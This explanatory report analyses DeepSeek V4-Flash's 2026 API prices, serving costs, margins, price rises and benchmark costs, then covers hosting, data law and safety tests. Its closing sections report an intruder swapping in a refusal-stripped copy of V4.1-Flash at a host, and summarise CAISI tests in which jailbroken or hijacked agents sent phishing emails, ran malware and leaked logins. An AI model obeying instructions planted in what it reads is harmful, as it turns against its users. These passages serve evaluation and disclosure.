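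DeepSeek had the money to sell at a loss after its first funding round in June. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026).

DeepSeek's planned listing could have given it a reason to keep its price very low. On 17 June, the Shanghai Stock Exchange published guidance for AI companies that want to list before they make a profit. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reports that such a company needs at least one model in large-scale use and has to disclose its user numbers, the volume of calls to its models and its download rankings. A very low price helps a company reach large-scale use and improve those figures.

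The listing rules are an unlikely reason for the price, because DeepSeek set V4-Flash's prices in April, before the guidance appeared and the round closed. It had also charged the same for new input and output on V2 in 2024. The timing doesn't rule out a subsidy, since Liang could have paid for losses before June. Liang also told investors in September that increasing revenue was not a priority, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元*.

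That leaves the premise that the price was below the serving cost. Most of the evidence is against it.

### Reported revenue and margins

According to 华尔街见闻, two unnamed people were the source of the figure that circulated in July, a gross margin of more than 50 percent on sales of V4 through the API. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Three unnamed people put annualized revenue at $400 million to $500 million.

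In late August, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July, citing two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances. The gross margin was 82.9 percent for the API and 44.6 percent for the whole company, according to a summary of the report in 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026).

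The chatbot probably explains most of the difference between the two margins. It is free and carries no advertising, so almost all revenue comes from the API. If the API brought in all 475 million yuan, its direct costs were about 81 million. The company's direct costs were about 263 million, which leaves 182 million for everything else.

DeepSeek has some freedom in dividing these costs between the API and the chatbot, since the same servers can presumably handle both paid and free requests. Assigning more of the cost to the chatbot would raise the API's margin. But even if DeepSeek assigned all 263 million yuan to the API, the API's revenue would have covered that amount, with 44.6 percent left over.

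张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍* compares the API's 82.9 percent margin with 39 percent for OpenAI in the first quarter and an expected 63 percent for Anthropic in 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are company-wide, so it is fairer to compare them with DeepSeek's 44.6 percent, which is slightly above OpenAI's margin and below Anthropic's.

The July and August revenue figures can both be right if revenue grew extremely fast. At $400 million to $500 million a year, DeepSeek would earn $70.7 million in about two months, rather than the seven months from January to July. But if revenue doubled every month and reached $35.6 million in July, the seven months would add up to $70.7 million, and July's revenue would be equivalent to $427 million a year. January's would have been about $0.6 million, close to the monthly average for 2025. Even this growth barely reconciles the figures, because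 the July report came out in the middle of that month and must have relied on earlier sales, when revenue would have been lower.

None of these reports gives a margin for V4-Flash alone, so DeepSeek could in theory have lost money on it and made up the loss on V4-Pro. But if V4-Flash had only covered its direct costs, it could have brought in at most 17.1 percent of API revenue, given the API's overall margin of 82.9 percent. That limit assumes the rest of the API had no direct costs, and any such costs would lower it.

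V4-Flash's share was probably larger than that. In the week ending 2 August, it ranked first on OpenRouter and V4-Pro ranked fourth, according to 雷达财经. V4-Pro's price was 3.1 times V4-Flash's for new input and output, and 1.3 times for cache hits. If the two models had a similar mix of tokens, V4-Pro, which handled fewer, would have earned at most 3.1 times as much as V4-Flash, so V4-Flash would have brought in at least 24 percent of their combined revenue. DeepSeek's own customers may have used the two models in different proportions from OpenRouter's customers.

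DeepSeek has not confirmed any of these figures, as 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元* (2026) notes, and it was raising money when they leaked. First-round investors had privileged access to its financial information, so some outsiders could have known the real numbers, but any shareholder also had an interest in the figures looking good.

### DeepSeek's figures for a day in 2025

DeepSeek has published its serving cost once, on 1 March 2025, for 24 hours of running its V3 and R1 models at the end of February. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day.

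The models processed 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion cache hits, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. At R1's prices, those tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit of 545 percent of cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5 percent.

The real profit was much lower because, as DeepSeek itself explained, it charged less for V3 than for R1, offered discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. The calculation also left out the costs of research, training and staff.

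Revenue figures that leaked in August 2026 imply that DeepSeek earned about $7 million in all of 2025, less than 13 days of the theoretical income. If traffic had stayed at the February level all year, the servers alone would have cost almost $32 million.

### An estimate for V4-Flash

The token counts and the hardware cost from 2025 are still useful, because they describe a real service under heavy load. The hardware cost of output is:

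cost per million tokens = rent per hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

In 2025, a server generating output produced about 14,800 tokens per second. At $16 an hour, that comes to 30 cents per million tokens, slightly more than the 28 cents DeepSeek later charged for V4-Flash.

The result is almost the same for the whole day's traffic. At V4-Flash's release prices, DeepSeek would have taken in $37,240 from new input, $958 from cache hits and $47,040 from output, or about $85,200 in total. It would therefore have roughly broken even using the hardware, software and much larger models of early 2025.

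V4-Flash should be much cheaper to serve than V3 and R1 because it uses 13 billion parameters per token, while they use 37 billion. If the hardware cost falls in the same proportion, the day's traffic would cost about $30,600 to serve and leave a margin of 64 percent, which is between the two margins reported for the API.

This proportion is the weakest part of the estimate. V4-Flash's compressed cache and drafting method should reduce the cost further. Agents would raise the cost, because their texts are much longer than the 2025 traffic's average of about 5,000 tokens. Increasing the context from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens adds about a third to the computation for each new token, based on the earlier count of arithmetic steps.

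The result also depends on how busy the servers are. The table shows the margin at two rents if the servers process only part of the traffic they could handle at the 2025 load.

| Traffic per server, compared with the 2025 load | Margin at $2 per chip-hour | Margin at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 28% |
| 75% | 52% | 4% |
| 50% | 28% | −44% |
| 25% | −44% | −187% |

DeepSeek would break even at 36 percent of the 2025 load if chip rent were $2, and at 72 percent if it were $4. A slower chip at the same rent would raise the cost per token, just as lower traffic would.

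Serving a single user costs far more per token than any of these cases. In LMSYS's test on H200 chips, V4 generated 266 tokens per second for one user with a short text. V4-Flash needs at least two of these chips to hold its weights. At $2 an hour per chip, a million output tokens would cost $4.18, or 15 times DeepSeek's price.

Demand also varies over the day. In the 2025 figures, DeepSeek ran its service on up to 278 servers at the busiest time and moved some of them to research and training at night. Keeping all 278 for customers around the clock would have cost 23 percent more. A company that only hosts models has to pay for idle servers in quiet hours or find someone else to use them.

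### What other hosts charge

Other companies that host V4-Flash have less reason than DeepSeek to sell at a loss, because they have no model of their own to promote. The table shows what the same day of traffic would cost at their prices, which are listed in the section on caching.

| Supplier | Income from the day's traffic | Difference from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $85,200 | – |
| DeepInfra | $51,300 | −40% |
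| Doubleword | $61,000 | −28% |
| A host on OpenRouter | $87,800 | +3% |

Two of the three hosts would charge much less than DeepSeek for the same work. One host's low price is weak evidence that the price covers the cost of serving the model, because the host may have investors who tolerate losses or spare chips that would otherwise earn nothing. But several hosts charge prices similar to or lower than DeepSeek's for new input and output, which is good evidence that these prices can cover that cost.

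All three charge at least five times as much as DeepSeek for cache hits, so their prices don't show that DeepSeek's charge for these covered its costs. If DeepSeek sold anything below cost, it was most likely cache hits.

A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek's price for cached input covered its cost. Loading the stored cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 7 milliseconds. Even if a $16-an-hour server did nothing else during that time, the transfer would cost about $0.0003 per million tokens, a ninth of the $0.0028 DeepSeek charged. The disks cost extra, but the price leaves a lot of room for that. The other hosts may lack such a disk system or see no need to pass on the savings.

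### The shortage of chips

The strongest evidence against a comfortable margin is DeepSeek's shortage of chips. According to 雷达财经, China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips were in short supply. US export controls also restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. Scarcity raises chip rents, and the table shows that a doubling to $4 would remove more than half of the estimated margin even on fully loaded servers.

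Huawei's chips could ease the shortage, but their effect on serving cost is uncertain. If a Huawei chip produced half as many tokens as an H800 for the same money, the margin on a busy server would fall from 64 to 28 percent.

A shortage means that customers wanted more than DeepSeek could supply at its price, which can happen even when the price covers the serving cost. DeepSeek said it raised prices in August to allocate its resources better and to encourage customers to move work to other hours. That fits a company whose servers were full during the day. A company losing money on every token would have had little reason to offer a lower price at night.

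DeepSeek also can't train new models on the chips it uses to serve V4-Flash. It devotes more than 70 percent of its computing power to training and less than 30 percent to running existing models, according to 张's September report. If Liang values faster research more than the revenue, the old price may have been too low for DeepSeek even though it covered the rent.

The company is looking for other ways to get more capacity. Liang told investors that in internal tests its smaller models ran well on gaming graphics chips, which would free better chips for training. 字母榜 reports that DeepSeek plans to build data centres and is said to be designing its own AI chip. 字母榜 estimates that developing such a chip with an older Chinese manufacturing process would have a one-off cost of about 3 billion yuan. That is more than six times DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of the year.

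### The full cost

DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in that period, so it spent about 2.5 yuan for every yuan it took in. When all its costs are counted, investors paid for part of what customers received, as they do at any company that develops its product at a loss.

The loss was still small next to the roughly 11 billion yuan DeepSeek spent on AI infrastructure over the same seven months, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元* (2026) warns that comparing this spending with revenue doesn't give the size of the loss. Part of the money went to renting servers and part to buying chips, and a company spreads the cost of chips it buys over the years it expects to use them.

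Most of the 11 billion yuan will therefore affect later results. If DeepSeek had spent all of it on equipment that lasts five years, the annual cost would be 2.2 billion yuan. Revenue at the July rate, about 2.7 to 3.4 billion yuan a year, would cover that but leave little for staff and electricity. If the equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would be 3.7 billion yuan, more than that revenue.

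By September, after the price increase, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, or about 6.7 billion yuan, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That would cover the cost of the equipment in either case. The old prices probably covered the cost of running V4-Flash but not the cost of DeepSeek's expansion.

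### What would settle the question

Someone could settle much of this question without DeepSeek's help by renting servers, running V4-Flash at full load with a realistic mix of requests, and publishing the rent and the tokens per hour. This measurement would replace the assumption that cost falls in proportion to active parameters. Only the rent and the load affect the estimate more than that assumption.

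The documents for DeepSeek's planned stock market listing could show what the company itself spends. As of July, it planned to finish its accounts by the end of December and apply to list around the turn of the year, according to 字母榜. On 9 September, CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's books but had not yet signed a formal agreement to prepare the company for listing, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026).

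Besides a single gross margin for the API, the documents would need to give each model's revenue and direct costs, the number of years DeepSeek expects its chips to last, and how it divides its servers between paying customers, the chatbot and training.

They should also disclose any computing power that DeepSeek gets from its shareholders at below-market prices. Tencent, which sells cloud computing, invested in both rounds. China Mobile and China Telecom joined in the second, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Nothing in these reports suggests that any of them gives DeepSeek a discount. But if one did, DeepSeek could report a high margin on V4-Flash while a shareholder paid part of the cost of serving it.

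## The price rise of 17 August and the models that followed

The prices behind the three-cent rating stayed in effect for two weeks after Reuters reported the rating. On 6 August, DeepSeek told customers that it would soon raise its API prices, "with a relatively large increase expected" (quoted in Cheng Yu, 2026, *DeepSeek to increase prices for AI services*). It published the new prices on 13 August, when it released the official V4-Pro, and began charging them at 00:00 Beijing time on 17 August. DeepSeek (2026) gave the starting time as 16:00 UTC on 16 August, so some English-language reports date the increase a day earlier.

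### The new price list

DeepSeek introduced peak and off-peak prices, charging twice as much from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time as at other hours. The table gives V4-Flash's prices in yuan per million tokens, from TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) and 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比* (2026).

| Kind of token | Old price | Off-peak | Peak | Rise off-peak | Rise at peak |
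|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 150% | 400% |
| New input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% | 200% |
| Output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 125% | 350% |

The off-peak rates were 50 percent lower than the peak rates, as DeepSeek announced, but still well above the prices they replaced. The increase was much larger than the peak-hour doubling DeepSeek had announced in June, which would have left off-peak prices unchanged.

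Cheng Yu wrote on 6 August, and Xu also reported, that DeepSeek was already charging double at peak times, but DeepSeek's own price page shows otherwise. According to the page, as quoted that month in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026), DeepSeek would "soon adopt" the policy and had not yet announced a start date.

The same page described the planned peak hours as daily, and the notices of 13 August made no exception for weekends. By early September, DeepSeek listed peak hours for Monday to Friday only, which reduced them from 49 hours a week to 35, about a fifth of all the hours in a week.

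The effect on a customer depends on the time zone. A Chinese office that uses the model evenly from 9:00 to 18:00 spends seven of its nine hours at peak prices and pays an average of 8 yuan per million output tokens, four times the old price. In New York, the summer peak hours run from 21:00 to midnight and from 2:00 to 6:00, so an office there pays the off-peak price for the whole working day. In Berlin, one of the two peak periods covers the morning, from 8:00 to 12:00.

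Headlines gave very different figures for the increase. Caixin reported rises of up to 1,100 percent, 北京商报 rises of up to 500 percent, and Rai rates more than four times as high. All three are correct. The first two concern cache hits on V4-Pro, which went from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 at peak (up 1,100 percent) and 0.15 off-peak (up 500 percent). Rai's figure fits V4-Flash's output price in dollars, which rose 371 percent, from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak. The rise was slightly smaller in yuan because DeepSeek's price list valued the dollar at about 7.1 yuan in April and about 6.8 in August.

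The 50-call agent session described in the section on caching had cost 4 cents on V4-Flash since late April. After the price rise, it cost 8.2 cents off-peak and 16.5 cents at peak, if all repeated input came from the cache. The peak figure is higher than the 12 cents the session would have cost when the preview came out, before DeepSeek cut the price of cache hits.

### Reactions

DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", which fits its shortage of chips. Industry experts cited by Cheng Yu took the advance notice as a sign that the official V4-Pro was close and would increase demand for computing power. They were right about the timing. Wang Chao, founder of the Chinese think tank Wenyuan, told 北京商报 that he had expected prices to multiply, or at least to match those of other Chinese models. He thought large-scale use of the official versions could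 make the service worse for everyone, and that higher prices were one way to prevent this.

Caixin interpreted the increase as a break with the long price war among Chinese developers. It certainly departed from DeepSeek's own role in that war, but several rivals had raised their prices months earlier.

Customers of APIYI, which resells access to models, could not benefit from the off-peak prices. The company announced that it would charge the peak price for V4-Flash and V4-Pro around the clock (APIYI, 2026), so customers who used V4-Flash at night paid twice DeepSeek's own price.

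Other customers could avoid the increase because the weights are open. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, 13 companies still offered V4-Flash in November, at median prices of $0.14 per million tokens for new input and $0.28 for output, the same as what DeepSeek charged before the increase. The blended price on that page implies a median of about $0.028 for cache hits, ten times DeepSeek's old price.

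At these median prices, the 50-call session costs 12.4 cents, less than DeepSeek charged at peak hours from 17 August and more than it charged off-peak. The session costs 6.6 cents at DeepInfra's listed prices, which were lower than DeepSeek's at any hour. Before the increase, DeepSeek had been the cheapest place to run a long agent session on its own model.

### The rating at the new prices

If V4-Flash used the same tokens as before, its new cost per task depends on how much of the old cost came from each kind of token:

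new cost = old cost × Σₖ sₖ × rₖ

Here *sₖ* is the share of the old cost that came from tokens of kind *k*, and *rₖ* is the new price of those tokens divided by the old one. In dollars, the price ratios are:

| Kind of token | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| New input | 1.57 | 3.14 |
| Output | 2.36 | 4.71 |

Whatever the shares, the total is multiplied by at least the smallest ratio and at most the largest. Three cents therefore became 4.7 to 7.5 cents off-peak and 9.4 to 15 cents at peak.

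Output made up about 82 percent of the $72 bill for the whole index, which allows a narrower estimate. If output made up the same share of the three cents, the off-peak cost in cents is 3 × (0.82 × 2.36 + 0.18 × *r*), where *r*, the multiplier for input, is between 1.57 and 2.50 depending on how much of the input was cached. That gives about 7 cents off-peak and 13 to 14 cents at peak. Claude Fable 5, at $3.15, would then have cost 44 to 47 times as much as V4-Flash off-peak and 22 to 24 times as much at peak.

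Artificial Analysis later published its own, lower figure of 11 cents per task for V4-Flash in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. It evidently used peak prices, because its blended price of $0.2 per million tokens fits the peak list ($0.23) and not the off-peak one ($0.115). The earlier estimate was probably too high because new input, whose price rose least, made up more of the three cents than of the $72. The newer banking tasks in version 4.1.1 of the index may also have changed the number of tokens.

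The 11 cents is the better starting point because it comes from actual token counts. Off-peak prices are half the peak prices, so the same tasks would cost 5.5 cents at night. The table compares both figures with the rivals' costs of 3 August. These comparisons are estimates because the rivals' costs come from the previous version of the index.

| Model | Cost on 3 August | Multiple at the old prices | Multiple off-peak | Multiple at peak |
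|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | 62 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | 105 | 57 | 29 |

V4-Flash was still far cheaper than the three models in the Reuters report, but it was no longer more than 100 times cheaper than any of them, even off-peak. GPT-5.6 Luna, at 5 cents per task, now cost about the same as V4-Flash off-peak and less than half as much at peak.

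The comparison with Sol changes even more if Sol runs below maximum effort. At its low setting, Sol scored 51 points for 18 cents per task. V4-Flash scored 52 and, at peak prices, cost only about 40 percent less. The 62-fold gap was measured against Sol at its most expensive setting, which scored 61 in this version of the index.

### V4-Pro-0813

DeepSeek put the official V4-Pro on sale late on 12 August and labelled it V4-Pro-0813. Customers could use it at the preview's prices for about four days. From 17 August, it cost exactly three times as much as V4-Flash for every kind of token.

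| Kind of token | Old price | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | $0.0036 | $0.022 | $0.044 |
| New input | $0.435 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| Output | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

DeepSeek's spring discounts had brought V4-Pro's cache-hit price almost down to V4-Flash's. Caixin's 1,100 percent figure came from restoring the gap. The cost of the 50-call session on V4-Pro rose from 11 cents to 25 off-peak and 50 at peak, still less than the 86 cents it would have cost at April's launch prices.

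The official version has the same architecture as the preview, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active for each token. DeepSeek published the weights, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 893 gigabytes. That is more than five times the size of V4-Flash.

The larger model, V4 Pro, was hard for a buyer to justify. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that it scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at 25 cents per task, one point more than V4-Flash at 11 cents. The preview of V4 Pro had scored 45 at 5 cents. The new prices alone would raise the cost about fivefold, even with the same number of tokens, since output at peak cost 4.6 times as much as before and cache hits 12 times as much.

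DeepSeek's own table made the model look stronger than this. On the security test Cybergym, it scored 83.3 percent, against 83.1 for Claude Fable 5, and 北京商报 concluded from the company's results that the model was close to Fable 5's level. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek reported 87.9 percent with its own harness, but outside tests gave lower results. Artificial Analysis measured 78.7 percent and Vals AI 54.7, each with a different harness. On the Intelligence Index, V4-Pro-0813 was still roughly ten points behind the best American models.

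### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek partly reversed the increase within a month. V4.1-Flash, which Franzen described on 10 September, costs less per token than V4-Flash did after 17 August and can also read images. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of the 50-call session.

| Model and period | Cache hit | New input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, until 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 4.0 cents |
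| V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | 8.2 cents |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 5.8 cents |
| V4-Flash, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | 16.5 cents |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 11.5 cents |

Off-peak, input was almost as cheap as in July, but output still cost more than twice as much. DeepSeek charged 57 percent less than V4-Flash's August prices for cache hits, 32 percent less for new input and only 9 percent less for output.

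These cuts reflect the model's design, which mainly makes reading cheaper. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. It uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes, whereas V4-Flash uses 13 billion in each case.

V4.1-Flash needs less computation per token to read than to write because its network is split into two halves of 20 layers. In V4-Flash, each layer computes the keys and values for later tokens from its own input, so every prompt token has to pass through the whole network. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers get their keys and values for distant text from the output of the lower 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore stop halfway, which saves nearly half of the computation for new input. Tokens the model writes still pass through all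 40 layers.

DeepSeek also shrank the KV cache. Several layers now share one set of stored entries, and some also share the choice of which entries to read. Each number in an entry takes 4 bits. These changes cut the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a million-token text needs 0.89 GB instead of roughly 3.5 GB.

The saving on disk is about eightfold because DeepSeek no longer stores the sliding-window entries there. V4-Flash must reprocess up to 5,504 tokens to rebuild missing window entries exactly. V4.1-Flash reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and rebuilds the entries approximately. DeepSeek reports that the approximation does negligible harm to the model's answers.

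The low price of cache hits can make a very large difference for an agent that keeps rereading a long text. In Franzen's example, an agent reads a stored text of 500,000 tokens 100 times. The 50 million cached tokens cost 15 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak. The same reading would cost 100 times as much on Kimi K3, about 133 times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol and about 167 times as much on Claude Opus 5. The example leaves out new input and output, which are part of any real agent's bill and for which the three rivals' prices are only 20 to 42 times those of V4.1-Flash.

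The technical report says that V4.1-Flash can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks", but there is no obvious way to check this claim. It also says that the model does worse than larger models on scientific agent work. Artificial Analysis found that even an improved version, which DeepSeek released in October, solved only 13 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work on a command line. The best model solved 63 percent.

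### Why 26 cents is not nine times three cents

The October version, V4.1-Flash-1017, costs 26 cents per task according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. That is about nine times the three cents of 3 August, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis had changed the tasks in between and DeepSeek had changed the prices.

The tasks became longer and harder in version 4.3 of the index, which dropped the banking test and the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond. It added AA-Briefcase (office work by agents), AutomationBench-AA (automated business workflows) and GDP.pdf (professional documents). It also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder version 4.0.

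The V4-Flash model stayed the same, so its results show how much each change mattered. The table lists its cost per task at maximum effort. All figures after the first use peak prices.

| Model | Index version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 4.1 | 50 | $0.03 |
| V4-Flash | 4.1.1 | 52 | $0.11 |
| V4-Flash | 4.3 | 35 | $0.22 |
| V4.1-Flash, September version | 4.3.2 | 39 | $0.27 |
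| V4.1-Flash, October version | 4.3.2 | 45 | $0.26 |

The new prices, along with a small effect from the changes in version 4.1.1, raised V4-Flash's cost per task from 3 cents to 11. The new tasks then doubled it to 22 cents, about seven times the original cost for the same model, and lowered its score by 17 points.

The 26 cents is therefore best compared with the 22 cents, although versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 also differ slightly. By that comparison, the October version costs somewhat more than V4-Flash and scores ten points higher. Its lower token prices did not make it cheaper per task, probably because it generates more output. The September version generated 89,000 output tokens per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*, while V4-Flash generated 62,000.

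Version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, moved the figures still further from the summer's. It gives 60 percent of the weight to tests in which the model works as an agent, up from half in version 4.1. One of these tests, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 programming tasks from real software projects and counts a solution only if it is good enough for the project's maintainers to accept.

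On version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis put DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 at $1.77 per task and 23 points. In August, on an earlier version, the same model had cost 25 cents per task and scored 53. Token prices were the same both times, so the sevenfold difference in cost per task reflects the change of version rather than a price rise by DeepSeek during the autumn.

### The cheapest well-known model since then

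DeepSeek no longer has the cheapest well-known model to run. In September, on version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort cost 1 cent per task, the lowest for any setting of Luna or V4-Flash, but it scored only 22. At its second-highest setting, Luna matched V4-Flash's score of 35 and was slightly cheaper, even compared with V4-Flash's off-peak cost.

Luna's advantage comes from producing fewer output tokens. At a score of 35 points, Artificial Analysis counted 24,000 output tokens per task for Luna and 62,000 for V4-Flash. If both models used the same number of tokens, the 50-call session would cost about 15 cents on Luna, nearly twice as much as on V4-Flash off-peak.

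V4.1-Flash did not regain the rating of cheapest well-known model to run. In October, its new version ranked 21st of 43 on cost among large models with open weights. Even its off-peak list prices were not the lowest from a well-known company. Franzen's September table lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash at $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 at a "Contributor" rate of $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output. The cost of a task on those models also depends on how much they write.

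As of early December, the best available evidence is that Luna at low effort is the cheapest well-known model per task, excluding models that their makers offer for free. That evidence is from September, and a cheaper model may have come out since. Luna's score of 22 at low effort was low even then, 16 points below its score at the highest setting.

The strongest models cost much more to run. Among the ten highest scorers on version 5 in late October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the cheapest at $0.96 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive at $13.04. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points at $10.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 32, which tied it with GLM-5.3 for the highest score among models with downloadable weights but left it well outside the top ten.

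## What the price leaves out: hosting, data and misuse

The three-cent figure is for customers who send their text to DeepSeek. Some organisations can't do that, or don't want to. They can use V4-Flash on another company's cloud, or download the weights and run it on their own machines.

### DeepSeek's own service

According to DeepSeek's privacy policy, the company processes and stores personal data in China. Its terms of use apply mainland Chinese law to disputes. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a foreign customer would have little chance of learning about a request for such assistance or contesting it.

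EU law generally lets European companies send personal data to China only if the data keeps a level of protection equivalent to the EU's. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that its app users' data had this protection, and reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful. The same rule applies when a company sends its customers' records through DeepSeek's API.

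DeepSeek's discount on cache hits also depends on keeping data. Whatever an agent has read stays on DeepSeek's disks in processed form, usually for a few hours to a few days.

### Another company's cloud

Microsoft offers V4-Flash-0731 on its Azure cloud and manages the model itself, with "no third-party dependencies". The customer's text therefore goes to Microsoft instead of DeepSeek. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. How long a host keeps prompts depends on its contract with the customer.

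An outside host may still be subject to Chinese law. SiliconFlow (2026), which sells access to V4-Flash in English to customers abroad, began as a Beijing company.

At July's prices, keeping the data away from DeepSeek added roughly 3 to 8 cents to the cost of the 50-call agent session.

Customers also have to trust that a host is running the model it advertises. In November 2026, an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced a copy of V4.1-Flash with a version altered to stop it refusing requests. The altered copy answered customers for 53 hours. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the copy did as well as the original on two ability benchmarks, so customers would have had trouble noticing the change from the quality of its work. Prime Intellect keeps no logs of requests and found no evidence that the intruder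 had recorded any.

### One's own machines

An organisation that runs V4-Flash on its own hardware doesn't have to send its text to any supplier, and mainly has to follow the law of its own country. It needs enough fast memory to hold the 167 GB of weights and the KV cache.

NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on its H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each. Three would hold the weights, but operators usually split a model across two, four or eight chips, so four is the practical minimum. Two of the newer H200 chips, with 141 GB each, have about 115 GB free after loading the weights. The cache takes 3.5 GB per million tokens, so there is room for about 30 texts of a million tokens each, less whatever memory the software needs. For a single user, two to four workstation cards are enough, as in Price's tests.

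Two H200 chips at $2 an hour each cost $96 a day. The same money would have paid for 3,200 benchmark tasks at the original three cents each, or about 870 at the 11 cents that Artificial Analysis measured after the August price rise. A small firm that used the chips to keep its data private and ran 200 such tasks a day would pay 48 cents for each, 16 times the original price, before paying anyone to maintain the machines.

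### Government restrictions

Most government restrictions target DeepSeek's service rather than its models. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems the following month, and Texas and New York banned the app from state devices. In July 2025, the Czech government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek's services. The Czech cyber agency's warning that led to this decision exempts open models that run locally and don't connect to DeepSeek's servers.

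The US defence authorization act for 2026 goes further by requiring the Department of Defense to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems. This requirement appears to cover the open weights wherever they run. Australia's wording is also broad enough that an agency could not safely assume a downloaded copy is allowed.

These measures all date from 2025, and governments may have amended some since. Outside defence work, none of them stops a private company from downloading the weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has itself run DeepSeek's V4-Pro preview weights on rented H200 and B200 chips.

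### Safety tests of DeepSeek's models

No official body appears to have published safety tests of V4-Flash-0731. The nine results in DeepSeek's model card all measure ability, and NVIDIA leaves guardrails to the user, according to its page. The available safety results are for other DeepSeek models.

In September 2025, CAISI carried out the broadest evaluation, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

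CAISI tested resistance to harmful requests with a common jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that gets around a model's refusals. It also tested hijacking, in which an agent encounters malicious instructions during a user's task, for example in an email it has to read. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

CAISI's second evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026), reports only ability and cost. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the same model's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Prime Intellect's notice adds some figures for V4.1-Flash because the company tested the original model alongside the altered copy.

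| Tester and date | DeepSeek model | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | Harmful requests with a jailbreak | Answered 94%; US models 8% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | Hijacked agents | 12 times as likely to obey as leading US models |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Repeated four times as many as US models |
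| CAISI, September 2025 | V3.1 | Cost at similar performance | One US model cost 35% less |
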